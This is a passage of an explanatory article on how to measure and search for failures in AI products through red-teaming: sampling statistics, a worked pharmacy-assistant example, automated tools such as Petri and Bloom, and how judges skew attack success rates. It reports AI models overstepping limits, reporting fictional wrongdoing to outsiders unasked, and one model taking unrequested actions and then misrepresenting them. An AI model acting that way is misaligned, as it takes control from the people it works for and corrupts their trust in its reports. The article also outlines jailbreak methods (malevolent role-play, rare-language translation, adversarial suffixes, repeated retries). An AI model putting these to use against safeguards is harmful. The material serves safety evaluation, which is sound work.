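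A tester who sends 1,000 random queries, once each, has about a 5% chance of catching a failure in either product. Other ways of testing give very different results. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure, assuming all of B's bad queries are about one topic that makes up 1% of use.

| Test | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random queries, once each | 4.9% | 4.9% |
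| 100 random queries, ten times each | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| One of B's bad queries, ten times | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 random queries on the bad topic, once each | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 random queries on other topics, once each | 4.9% | 0% |

Once a tester of product B has found a bad query, asking it ten times will expose the failure 99.9% of the time, since the chance of ten safe answers in a row is 0.5^10. In product A, every query is equally likely to produce a failure, so searching for bad queries doesn't help. The tester can only collect more answers, and needs about 60,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

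Repeating random queries makes testing worse in product B, because the tester tries fewer different queries and spends nearly all the repeats on ones that never fail. It is better to try many queries once and repeat only those that look suspicious.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for benchmark scores. It separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises from which questions the test happens to include. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. In product A, all the variance in whether a random test fails is prediction noise, while in product B about half is data noise from the choice of query.

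Averaging over more answers to the same questions reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so the rule of three can mislead when queries are repeated. Suppose a tester asks 100 random queries 30 times each and gets 3,000 safe answers. Dividing 3 by 3,000 suggests a failure rate of at most 0.1%. But the tester has tried only 100 queries, and if failures are concentrated as they are in product B, up to 3% of all queries could be bad.

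### Where search pays

Searching for failures helps when they are concentrated in certain queries. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind show in a theorem that if testers knew the failure probability of every starting condition, they would find a failure fastest by repeating the one with the highest probability. This would take an average of two tries in product B, but 20,000 in product A, whichever query they chose.

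Testers don't know these probabilities, but even a rough guess can save many trials. Uesato and colleagues trained a program to predict which conditions would make a simulated car crash or a simulated humanoid fall. It learned from earlier versions of the same systems, which failed more often. With random testing, the typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 trials, while the guided search needed about 33 trials to find a fall. For the car, random testing needed about 1,000 trials to find a crash and the guided search about 5. These gains depended on the finished systems failing in much the same situations as the earlier ones. That is less certain for a chatbot whose developers have trained it to stop its known failures.

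Organising tests into groups helps much less than concentrating them where failures could occur. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compared random testing of ordinary software with a method that divides the possible inputs into groups and samples each group. In the paper's first simulations, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as group-based testing. Group-based testing gained a clear advantage only when it sampled more heavily in places where failures could occur. This suggests that a red team's checklist may do little better than random testing if it gives every topic equal attention, and that red teams benefit from having a good reason to suspect a particular topic.

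A bad guess can leave the team worse off than random testing, as the last row of the table shows. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues add that testers who hunt for faults may spend their time on ones that users would almost never meet. Random tests drawn from normal use tend to find the most common failures first. But Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, and a red team may reasonably spend weeks on a very rare failure if that failure could kill someone.

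Results from a search for failures also don't measure how often a product fails in ordinary use. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests that look for failures, which should use peculiar inputs, from tests meant to give confidence in everyday performance, which should use typical ones. If a red team tries 1,000 peculiar queries and finds 20 failures, it has not shown that 2% of ordinary queries fail. If it finds none, it can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use either.

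### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Real models probably fall somewhere between products A and B. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied repeated attempts to get harmful answers from several well-known models, using 159 requests. For each request, the chance of at least one success followed the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, but the average over all the requests did not, because p varied so much between them.

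Suppose one request has a 0.1 chance (p) of producing a harmful answer on each try, and another has a p of 0.0001. Over 100 tries, the first almost always produces at least one harmful answer and the second almost never does, so the average chance is about 50%. Putting the average p, about 0.05, into the formula predicts 99% instead. A tester who knows only the average failure rate therefore cannot work out how likely persistent users are to get a harmful answer.

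Asking each query many times is more informative. With 10,000 answers per query, about 39% of product A's queries would fail at least once, compared with 0.01% of product B's. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran this kind of test on five open models, using 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They first generated one deterministic answer to each request by always choosing the most probable token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1 and had another model judge all the answers. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

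| Model | One deterministic answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one of the 313 requests when it generated answers deterministically, but with repeated sampling it gave at least one harmful answer to 56 of them. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more once each model had answered every request more than 1,000 times.

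A request counts in the last column if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is a poor guide to how often a single answer is harmful. The other 26% of requests could also produce harmful answers, because by the rule of three, p(x) could be as high as 0.03% even after 10,000 safe answers.

The second test also chose words differently and drew many more answers than the first, so the table cannot separate the effects of these two changes. A deterministic setting can hide a harmful answer that starts with a slightly less likely word, however many times the tester asks. One answer at temperature 1 would have been a fairer baseline. Repetition clearly matters, though, because the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more samples at the same temperature.

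*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a similar effect with far fewer samples. It counts prompts for which a model's deterministic answer was safe but at least one of eight sampled answers was harmful. More capable models tended to have a larger share of their risk hidden this way. This comparison, too, changes both the decoding setting and the number of answers.

The five models in Angell and colleagues' experiment are small by current standards, and the researchers tested only single questions, without the long reasoning that many newer models do before they answer. With so many answers, a judge that wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 10,000 would put most requests in the last column. The exact percentages may not carry over to a current commercial product. But the experiment shows that a model can refuse a request the first time a tester tries it and still have a measurable chance of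 answering it on a later try.

### When users differ from the test sample

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will send. Frankl and colleagues apply the same condition to any reliability estimate based on testing. If the users change, the calculated limit on the failure rate can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

Suppose product B passes 1,000 random tests, which puts an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. Then a news story makes many people ask about product B's bad topic, and the share of bad queries rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The failure rate rises from 0.005% to 0.5%, above the limit, although nobody has changed the product. The story would make no difference to product A, where every query is equally risky. Because product B's failures are concentrated in one topic, searching for them is worthwhile, but random tests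 are a poor guide to how often new users will meet them.

Even a change of wording can affect how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. They then estimated p(x) for each version using importance sampling, a method that needs fewer samples to measure rare failures. Some rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 7 million with the original wording and one in 700 with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original would almost certainly have missed the failure, while some users might well have chosen the riskier wording by accident.

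Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. They suggest that data from a beta test can make the two more similar, but add that such data does not address changes over time. Butler and Finelli note that measuring a changing failure rate takes even more testing than measuring a constant one, because testers have to measure it separately at each point in time.

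People who want a harmful answer violate the assumption even more, because they try again after a refusal, keep the wordings that work and may share them with others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, warn that tests with one attempt per request understate the risk from people who keep retrying, and that their own estimates may change with the mix of requests. If a query gets a harmful answer 0.3% of the time, someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Once someone has found one of product B's bad queries, anyone they share it with will need only about two tries to get a harmful answer.

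## How is a systematic search for failures carried out?

In a systematic search, the red team decides which harms matter and who might encounter them, writes queries that could lead to those harms, runs the queries and judges the answers. It keeps the queries that caused failures or came closest to causing them, varies them, runs the new versions and repeats the process, recording which parts of the product it has tried. Without the near misses, the team would have nothing to guide its search until it found an outright failure.

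The loop resembles the flaw hypothesis method from security testing, except that an AI red team has to check most of its guesses by running the product. Runs take time and money, so the team has to decide how to allocate them.

### One pass for a pharmacy's assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to launch a customer assistant that answers questions about medicines, looks up prescriptions and orders refills. The red team starts with what the product can do, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend. Because the assistant can look up prescriptions, it could show one to the wrong person, a risk that an assistant limited to giving opening hours would not have. The team also considers what the underlying model can do. Some attacks disguise a request in encoded text, and trying these on a small model that can't read the encoding would probably waste runs.

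The team can afford 10,000 runs and divides them among the harms:

| Harm | Who might meet it | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice about medicines | Customers and carers | 4,000 |
| A poor response to an overdose or a suicidal customer | Customers in distress | 2,000 |
| Showing someone else's prescriptions | Scammers, prying relatives | 2,000 |
| Ordering the wrong refill | Customers | 1,000 |
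| Refusing reasonable questions | Customers | 500 |
| Reserve for harms nobody listed | Anyone | 500 |

Advice about medicines gets the most runs because customers will ask for it every day and a wrong answer could kill someone. Refusals get few runs because 500 should turn up plenty of them if they are common enough to be a nuisance. A team with forecasts of how often each failure will occur could use them to adjust how the runs are divided.

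To use the 4,000 runs on medicines, the team lists all 200 combinations of ten types of medicine, five types of customer and four languages. It writes five questions for each combination and runs all 1,000 questions once, because trying many different queries finds concentrated failures faster than repeating a few. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 for danger, and a score of 7 or more counts as a failure. Suppose four answers fail and another 46 come close, for example by giving the right dose but leaving out a warning.

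The team then runs each of these 50 questions 20 more times, another 1,000 runs in total. One question comes from a Spanish-speaking carer who asks whether her father can take a cold remedy with his usual painkiller. Both contain paracetamol, and full doses of the two together could damage his liver. The assistant misses this in three of its 20 answers, so p(x) is between about 3% and 38%, with 95% confidence. Even 3% would be alarming. Another question that failed in the first round gets 20 safe answers this time, but the team keeps it on the list because its p(x) could still be as high as 14%.

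For the third round, the team takes the ten worst questions, writes 20 versions of each and runs every version five times. Each version changes one thing, such as the language, the medicine or the customer's age. If the paracetamol failure occurs in all four languages, but almost only when the customer uses brand names, the team can guess that the assistant fails to recognise the ingredients behind brand names, and can look for other pairs of products that share an ingredient.

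The last 1,000 runs go to new questions, mostly in combinations where the team has found no failures so far. Otherwise, the team would keep returning to the kinds of failures it found first. The team records safe answers as well as failures, since a combination with no failures in five runs is much less reassuring than one with none in 500.

An experiment in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) supports repeating the near misses. The researchers ran 50 test scenarios five times each and scored how strongly a model showed an unwanted behaviour. Scenarios with high or low average scores gave similar results each time, while those with middling averages varied a lot. This is partly because an average near either end of the scale leaves little room for variation. Even so, a single run of a borderline query is a poor guide to the next one.

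### Searching by hand

Early red-teaming of language models was mostly manual. *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, a 2023 study based on 28 interviews with people who did it, describes how they experimented and helped one another to find a model's limits, without malicious intent.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) ran a large search of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, and the workers made 38,961 attacks. After each message, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, so each message gave two chances to catch a failure.

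Without telling the workers which was which, the researchers varied the model behind the assistant. It came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and four types:

- a plain language model
- the same model with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation in its instructions
- a model that wrote 16 answers and showed the two that a scoring program rated least harmful, a method known as rejection sampling
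- a model that the researchers had trained to score well with that program, which had itself learned from people's judgments

Only the last type became harder to break as it grew, while the other three showed no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling was the hardest to break or tied for hardest at every size, though often because its answers were evasive. These results come from the scoring program. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size for any type.

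Gaps in the data show what even a large search can miss. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers reused the same template repeatedly because the pay rewarded speed. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers also knew of a successful kind of attack, in which the model plays a malevolent character, that a few colleagues had found informally but that appeared in none of the nearly 39,000 released attempts.

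Weidinger and colleagues tried to prevent such gaps by randomly assigning each tester a rule to break, a level of aggressiveness, a kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. The 8,360 resulting conversations covered most of the groups evenly. They were no more alike than conversations from two earlier exercises with open-ended instructions, even though these testers had detailed ones. Testing combinations of race and gender also showed that the model was more likely to stereotype some groups of non-white women than its separate results for race and gender would predict.

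Testers were not significantly better at attacking their own demographic group, although the researchers had expected them to be. When people judged the conversations, however, annotators from the targeted group thought the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. For this kind of harm, personal experience seems more useful for recognising failures than for causing them.

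### Experts, languages and distressed users

A search can miss a failure because nobody asked the right question or because nobody recognised the answer as harmful. Experts help with both. A pharmacist would think to ask about taking two products that contain the same ingredient, and would notice if a fluent answer didn't mention the danger.

Language and culture raise similar problems. Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training was entirely in English, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Models have plenty of text to learn from in all four, so the result may not hold for less widely written languages. Translating an English list of tests would also miss harms that depend on local circumstances. At the pharmacy, a tester from another country might know that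 some customers still call a medicine by a brand name they grew up with, which belongs to a different drug here.

Testers who play distressed users need to notice how a reply might affect the reader. A reply to someone grieving can be polite and accurate but still make things worse. Microsoft is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for these tests, which cover scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and the possible harm to the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think only people can assess the full range of such conversations. They give no measurements to support this, and automated tools now score some related problems, such as encouraging a user's delusions. But people still have to define a bad reply before a team can automate the scoring.

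### Searching with another model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to automate the search. One model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) flagged offensive replies. The first model wrote 500,000 questions when given only a general request for questions to ask someone. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%.

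The researchers then tried to find failures more often. They showed the question-writing model examples of questions that had worked, then trained it on such questions, and finally used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, in this case drawing an offensive reply. The best version drew one more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well, so the training reinforced that question.

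It is easy to see why. Suppose one family of questions succeeds 40% of the time and another 10%, and the search devotes a share w of its questions to the first. Its expected success rate is

0.4w + 0.1(1 − w)

which is highest when w = 1. A search that earns its reward only from success should therefore drop the second family altogether, even if its failures are more dangerous. It also earns nothing extra for finding a third. Perez and colleagues limited this effect by penalising the model for straying too far from its original way of writing. A stronger penalty produced more varied questions but fewer offensive replies.

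Attacks from recent models also become less varied with training. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one model to attack another and rewarded it only for success. A program turned each attack into a list of numbers that placed similar texts close together, and diversity was measured as the average distance between attacks aimed at the same harmful behaviour. In three runs, diversity fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting level, while the success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied at first, so a shorter experiment might have suggested the opposite. The models were small, and the study included no comparison runs that rewarded diversity, so it doesn't show how much such a reward would have helped.

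Success and diversity don't always conflict. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper, found that the more successful of its trained models also tended to produce more varied attacks, although successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models.

### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to add a novelty bonus to the reward. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, where they trained a model to write prompts that would make an older model, GPT-2-xl, produce toxic text. With the bonus, 31% of GPT-2-xl's outputs were toxic, compared with under 1% without the prompts. When they removed the bonus, the search got stuck on prompts that repeated little more than "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic.

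Another remedy is to make queries compete only with similar ones. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a family of methods called quality-diversity search. One version sorts queries into a grid, for example by writing style and type of harm, and keeps the best query in each cell. At the pharmacy, a moderately successful query about privacy would survive even if every query about painkillers did better. The grid still covers only the features its designers thought of, so if they left out language, the search could use only English queries without anyone noticing.

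These methods can find more failures than random testing while reaching as many different groups of failures, though not on every test. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, a 2026 study of five systems, measured what share of these groups each method reached. Its diversity-guided search and random sampling both averaged 78%, but the guided search found substantially more failures. On a test called SafeQA, however, random sampling reached 65% of the groups and the guided search only 50%.

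A search can also look for categories of query. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories that can be described plainly, such as queries in a certain language about a certain subject, and that often lead a model to break its developer's rules for how it should behave. They want categories broad enough to occur in real use and narrow enough to cause the failure reliably. Some other automated methods produce odd strings of characters that break a model but no customer would type. The finding about brand names at the pharmacy describes a category of realistic queries, which is more useful to the people fixing the assistant than a list of 160 bad answers.

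### When nobody has defined the failure

These automated searches need a way to recognise a failure before they start. Casper and colleagues argue that red teams often don't have one, and that their task is often like looking for "a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles". They add that if a program can already recognise a failure efficiently, the developer could use it to filter the training data or the answers, and red-teaming would then add little. That argument goes a bit too far, since a team may still want to know how often a known failure gets past the filter. But it explains why a search that relies on an existing classifier is unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar problem.

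One method has three steps. The team first collects a varied sample of the model's outputs. People then label the sample to establish what counts as a failure, and the team trains a classifier on the labels. Finally, the team uses the classifier to guide an automated search for failures.

The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-3, looking for false statements. They found that many outputs were opinions or too obscure to call true or false, so they added a third label, "neither". A classifier trained on 20,000 statements labelled by people led the search to prompts about American politics, which drew out claims on subjects that often attract misinformation. For comparison, the researchers also ran the search with a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. That search soon began producing toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably marked as false.

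The pharmacy's team might likewise begin by defining dangerous advice as a wrong dose. After reading a few hundred answers, it might notice some that give the right dose to a customer who has just mentioned a condition that makes the medicine unsafe. The team would then have to change its definition and judge the earlier answers again.

### PyRIT, Petri and Bloom

A red-teamer using PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, chooses an objective and combines ready-made parts, including sets of prompts, ways of transforming them, automated attack strategies and programs that score the answers. PyRIT can repeat a test many times so that the red-teamer can estimate how often a failure occurs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it helped their team find serious flaws faster and cover more risks, but they don't give figures for how much.

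Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, carries out more of the search itself. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, and an "auditor" model plans a test, plays the user and simulates any tools the target model tries to use. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

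In a pilot with 111 situations and 14 models, some models that found evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. They sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time and found that models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Anthropic cautions that 111 situations are too few to explore many unusual cases and that using AI models as auditors limits what the tests can find.

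Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of situations to 181 and used two auditor models, which gave 362 transcripts for each model tested. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. In 2026 Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see Petri's results as neutral.

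Petri is for discovering unexpected behaviour, while Bloom measures how common a known behaviour is. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom's models write scenarios that might provoke it, act them out with the target model and score the results. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and going along with a user's delusions. To test whether Bloom could detect known differences, they also gave models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways. Bloom could tell the altered models from the unaltered ones for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model already did just as often.

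The results depended heavily on which model ran the conversations. One of the odd behaviours raised the average score by about six points on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 ran them, but by only about one point when GPT-5 did. A team that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent. An automated search may find no failures because the product is safe or because the searching model was bad at provoking them, and trying a second searching model is an easy way to check.

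### Do automated searches beat people?

Direct comparisons of automated and human testing are scarce, and the clearest ones are older than Petri and Bloom. Perez and colleagues compared their automated questions with ones that paid testers had written to provoke a chatbot. Questions from one version of their reinforcement-learning method matched the testers' in both variety and success at provoking it. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained model and at most 19% from the trained ones. The automated search found more cases where an inoffensive question led to a bad reply.

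*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper on searching with a reward for novelty, reports that automated search clearly outperformed people. None of the human participants could get a reply that a classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, and the automated search could. But one of the search's listed successes was a question about whether a cat was a good friend. The model politely replied that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier rated that reply 98.7% likely to be toxic. Few people would have submitted it as a failure, so the comparison may partly have rewarded the automated search for finding the classifier's mistakes.

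In current practice, people think up most of the failures to look for, and automated systems test for them. When working on new situations, Petri's developers spend most of their time thinking up possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues. They then read transcripts to check that the auditor did what they intended. In a later Anthropic study of AI agents, researchers similarly imagined settings where a failure would do harm, ran them in Petri and followed up by hand. Testing each idea takes much less effort with automation, but the search is unlikely to find a harm that nobody suggested.

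### When to stop

A team that stops finding new kinds of failure may have found nearly all of them, or it may have run out of ideas. It can't tell which from the number of new findings alone. The search that kept producing questions about invisibility would have looked almost finished, because it rarely found anything new.

Statisticians can say something more precise when the failures come from a random sample. The method comes from the study of species. Suppose a biologist catches 100 butterflies, and five of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is then about 5%. In general, if s kinds have appeared exactly once among n observations, the estimate is

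chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ s/n

The statistician I. J. Good published this formula and credited it to Alan Turing. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) suggests using it to decide when to release software, with beta testers' reports as the observations and defects as the species.

Suppose the pharmacy runs a preview with 20,000 conversations. The assistant fails in 100 of them, and eight kinds of failure occur only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about 8 in 100, or 8%. The chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure is 8 in 20,000, or 0.04%. At 100,000 conversations a day, about 40 a day would contain a kind of failure that the preview missed.

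The estimate is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, while the true figure was 27.7%. In individual samples the estimate was too low almost half the time, so a cautious developer should leave a margin above the estimate.

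Like the rule of three, the formula applies only to the source of the sample, so results from an automated search can't give the chance that an ordinary user will encounter a new kind of failure. Repeating questions distorts the estimate further. Suppose that, in the pharmacy's first 1,000 questions, two of the four failures involved shared ingredients, one a child's dose and one a medicine unsafe in pregnancy. Two kinds appeared only once, so the next failure had about a 50% chance of being a new kind, although four failures are far too few for a reliable estimate. After all 4,000 runs, the team might have 160 failures, with two kinds seen only once, which would lower the estimate to 1.25%. Most of that drop would come from repeating questions the team already knew caused failures.

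Even with a proper sample, the rate of new kinds of failure isn't enough to work out how many remain. A 4% chance that the next failure is a new kind could come from one undiscovered kind that accounts for 4% of all failures, or from thousands that each account for a tiny fraction. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes other methods that estimate the number of unseen kinds. One, the Chao estimator, uses the number of kinds seen once (f₁) and the number seen twice (f₂) to estimate that at least about f₁²/(2f₂) kinds remain unseen. With eight kinds seen once and four seen twice, the estimate is at least about eight more. Another method predicts how many new kinds will appear in an additional sample, but it becomes unstable once that sample is bigger than the original. After 20,000 preview conversations, the pharmacy could make a reasonable prediction about the next 20,000, but not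 about the next two million.

All these figures depend on how the team sorts its failures, because every failure is new if each wording counts as a separate kind, and none are if they all count as "bad advice". A workable rule is to count two failures as the same kind if a single repair would probably fix both. The team should also calculate the estimate separately for serious harms, so that mistakes about opening hours don't hide a dangerous gap. It should start counting again after a repair, because one fault can conceal others. For example, if the assistant crashes whenever a customer uploads a prescription, the team can't test how well it reads prescriptions until the crash is fixed.

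The pharmacy's team could therefore set conditions for stopping before it starts. It might stop searching for dangerous advice once every combination in the grid has had at least 20 runs, a new pharmacist and a second searching model have both failed to find another serious kind of failure, and the estimate from preview conversations has fallen below an agreed limit. With 200 combinations, the first condition would take 4,000 runs, the entire budget for that harm. The team would have to find more money, use a coarser grid, or launch with some combinations barely tested and recorded as such.

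## What counts as a failure, and when can results be compared?

Any count of failures depends on a criterion for what is unacceptable and on a judge (the person, rule or model that applies the criterion). In the pharmacy's first round, four answers reached the danger score of 7 that counted as a failure, and 46 came close. With a cut-off of 6, some of those 46 would also have counted, and the same assistant would have looked worse.

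### Borrowed definitions of harm

Researchers often use someone else's definition of failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted an earlier definition or left the decision to the judging model.

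Different kinds of judge also test for different things. The simplest is a program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every other answer as a success for the attacker. Safety classifiers use categories of harm that their developers chose. Language models used as judges follow written instructions, from one line to a long list of rules. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is untrue. The phrase-matching program counts this as a successful attack. A classifier might too, depending on whether its categories include misinformation, and a person may well decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

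### Eight judges, one set of answers

Wan and colleagues tested how much the judge matters by giving the same 1,040 answers to eight judges of the kinds these papers use. The answers came from two small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. An automated attack had added a computed string of characters to each of 520 harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 failures. The table shows the mistakes that six of the judges made, measured against those labels.

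| Judge | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

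GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale flagged 48 answers as failures, as many as the annotator did, but the annotator considered a third of them safe. A matching total is therefore weak evidence that a judge works. Agreement among judges is also weak evidence. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 39 of the annotator's 48 failures were among the other 112.

One judge, the HarmBench classifier, made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while another, OpenAI Moderation, did the reverse. The human labels showed little difference between the models. Only OpenAI Moderation's gap remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

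The two gaps had different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures, nearly all of them answers to requests for misinformation. It looks for unambiguous examples of the requested behaviour, so it may have applied a stricter criterion than the annotator. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the annotator called safe, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Flagging those refusals was a mistake under any sensible definition of harm. OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without seeing the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can be flagged.

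The success rate also depended on the cut-off. It was 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on the 1–5 scale, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5, as some papers do.

The experiment's labels came from a single annotator, who used a criterion written after a trial run and could check computer code more easily than claims about an unfamiliar country. The models are old, and all the requests were in English and from one dataset. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a current product. The choice of judge did not affect every conclusion. A second attack, which altered the models' internal workings to suppress refusals, beat the first by at least 58 percentage points under all eight judges. The choice matters most when the true difference is small, as it often will be between two products that refuse nearly everything.

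Judges can also differ far more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages and the answers back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the three small models they tested, 31 of 50 selected answers only repeated the request in English, which gave no help but contained no refusal.

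### What a success rate measures

Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is an estimate, and that researchers should ask what it estimates. They draw a parallel with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. Anyone who calls the new treatment better is also claiming that future patients would do similarly well, and that three-year survival is a good measure of "better" regardless of side effects and cost.

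If the 65% were a two-year survival rate and the 40% a three-year rate, the comparison would be worthless however many patients took part, because the two figures would estimate different things. A competent medical researcher would not make this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues found the equivalent in well-known papers on jailbreaks.

The threat model for an AI product defines the quantity to estimate. It must specify what counts as a failure, the range of harmful requests people might make, and the conditions, such as what access an attacker has. Researchers must also choose how to combine the results of several tries at the same request. Two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate the same quantity, or quantities that can sensibly be compared, and if both tests measure accurately. The definition of failure must also be relevant to safety. A researcher could perfectly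 measure how often a product's answers contain the word "hibiscus" and learn nothing about whether the product is safe.

The choice of requests can also distort a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Another ten were meant to make a product break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, answering seven would have been borderline, and answering the other two would have been allowed. A product that answers such questions will get a high failure rate without doing anything its developer forbids.

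### One product, many percentages

The number of tries is the easiest condition to overlook. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One report could give the attack's success rate as 1% and another as 63%, and both would be correct for the same product. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every try works, which would make the same attack's success rate 0.01% over two tries.

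Which figure to use depends on the threat model. The 1% figure applies to someone who tries once, and the 63% figure to someone who can keep trying freely. Counting an attack as successful only if every try works makes sense when the attacker needs a dependable method, but it would be reckless for a product that could injure someone with a single answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a real example of comparing success rates that were counted differently. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack method succeeded against a Llama 2 model for 89% of requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. For their own method, they sampled 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used the most promising one. For the rival, they sampled one. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. Huang and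 colleagues' method may still have been better, but we can't tell from these two figures.

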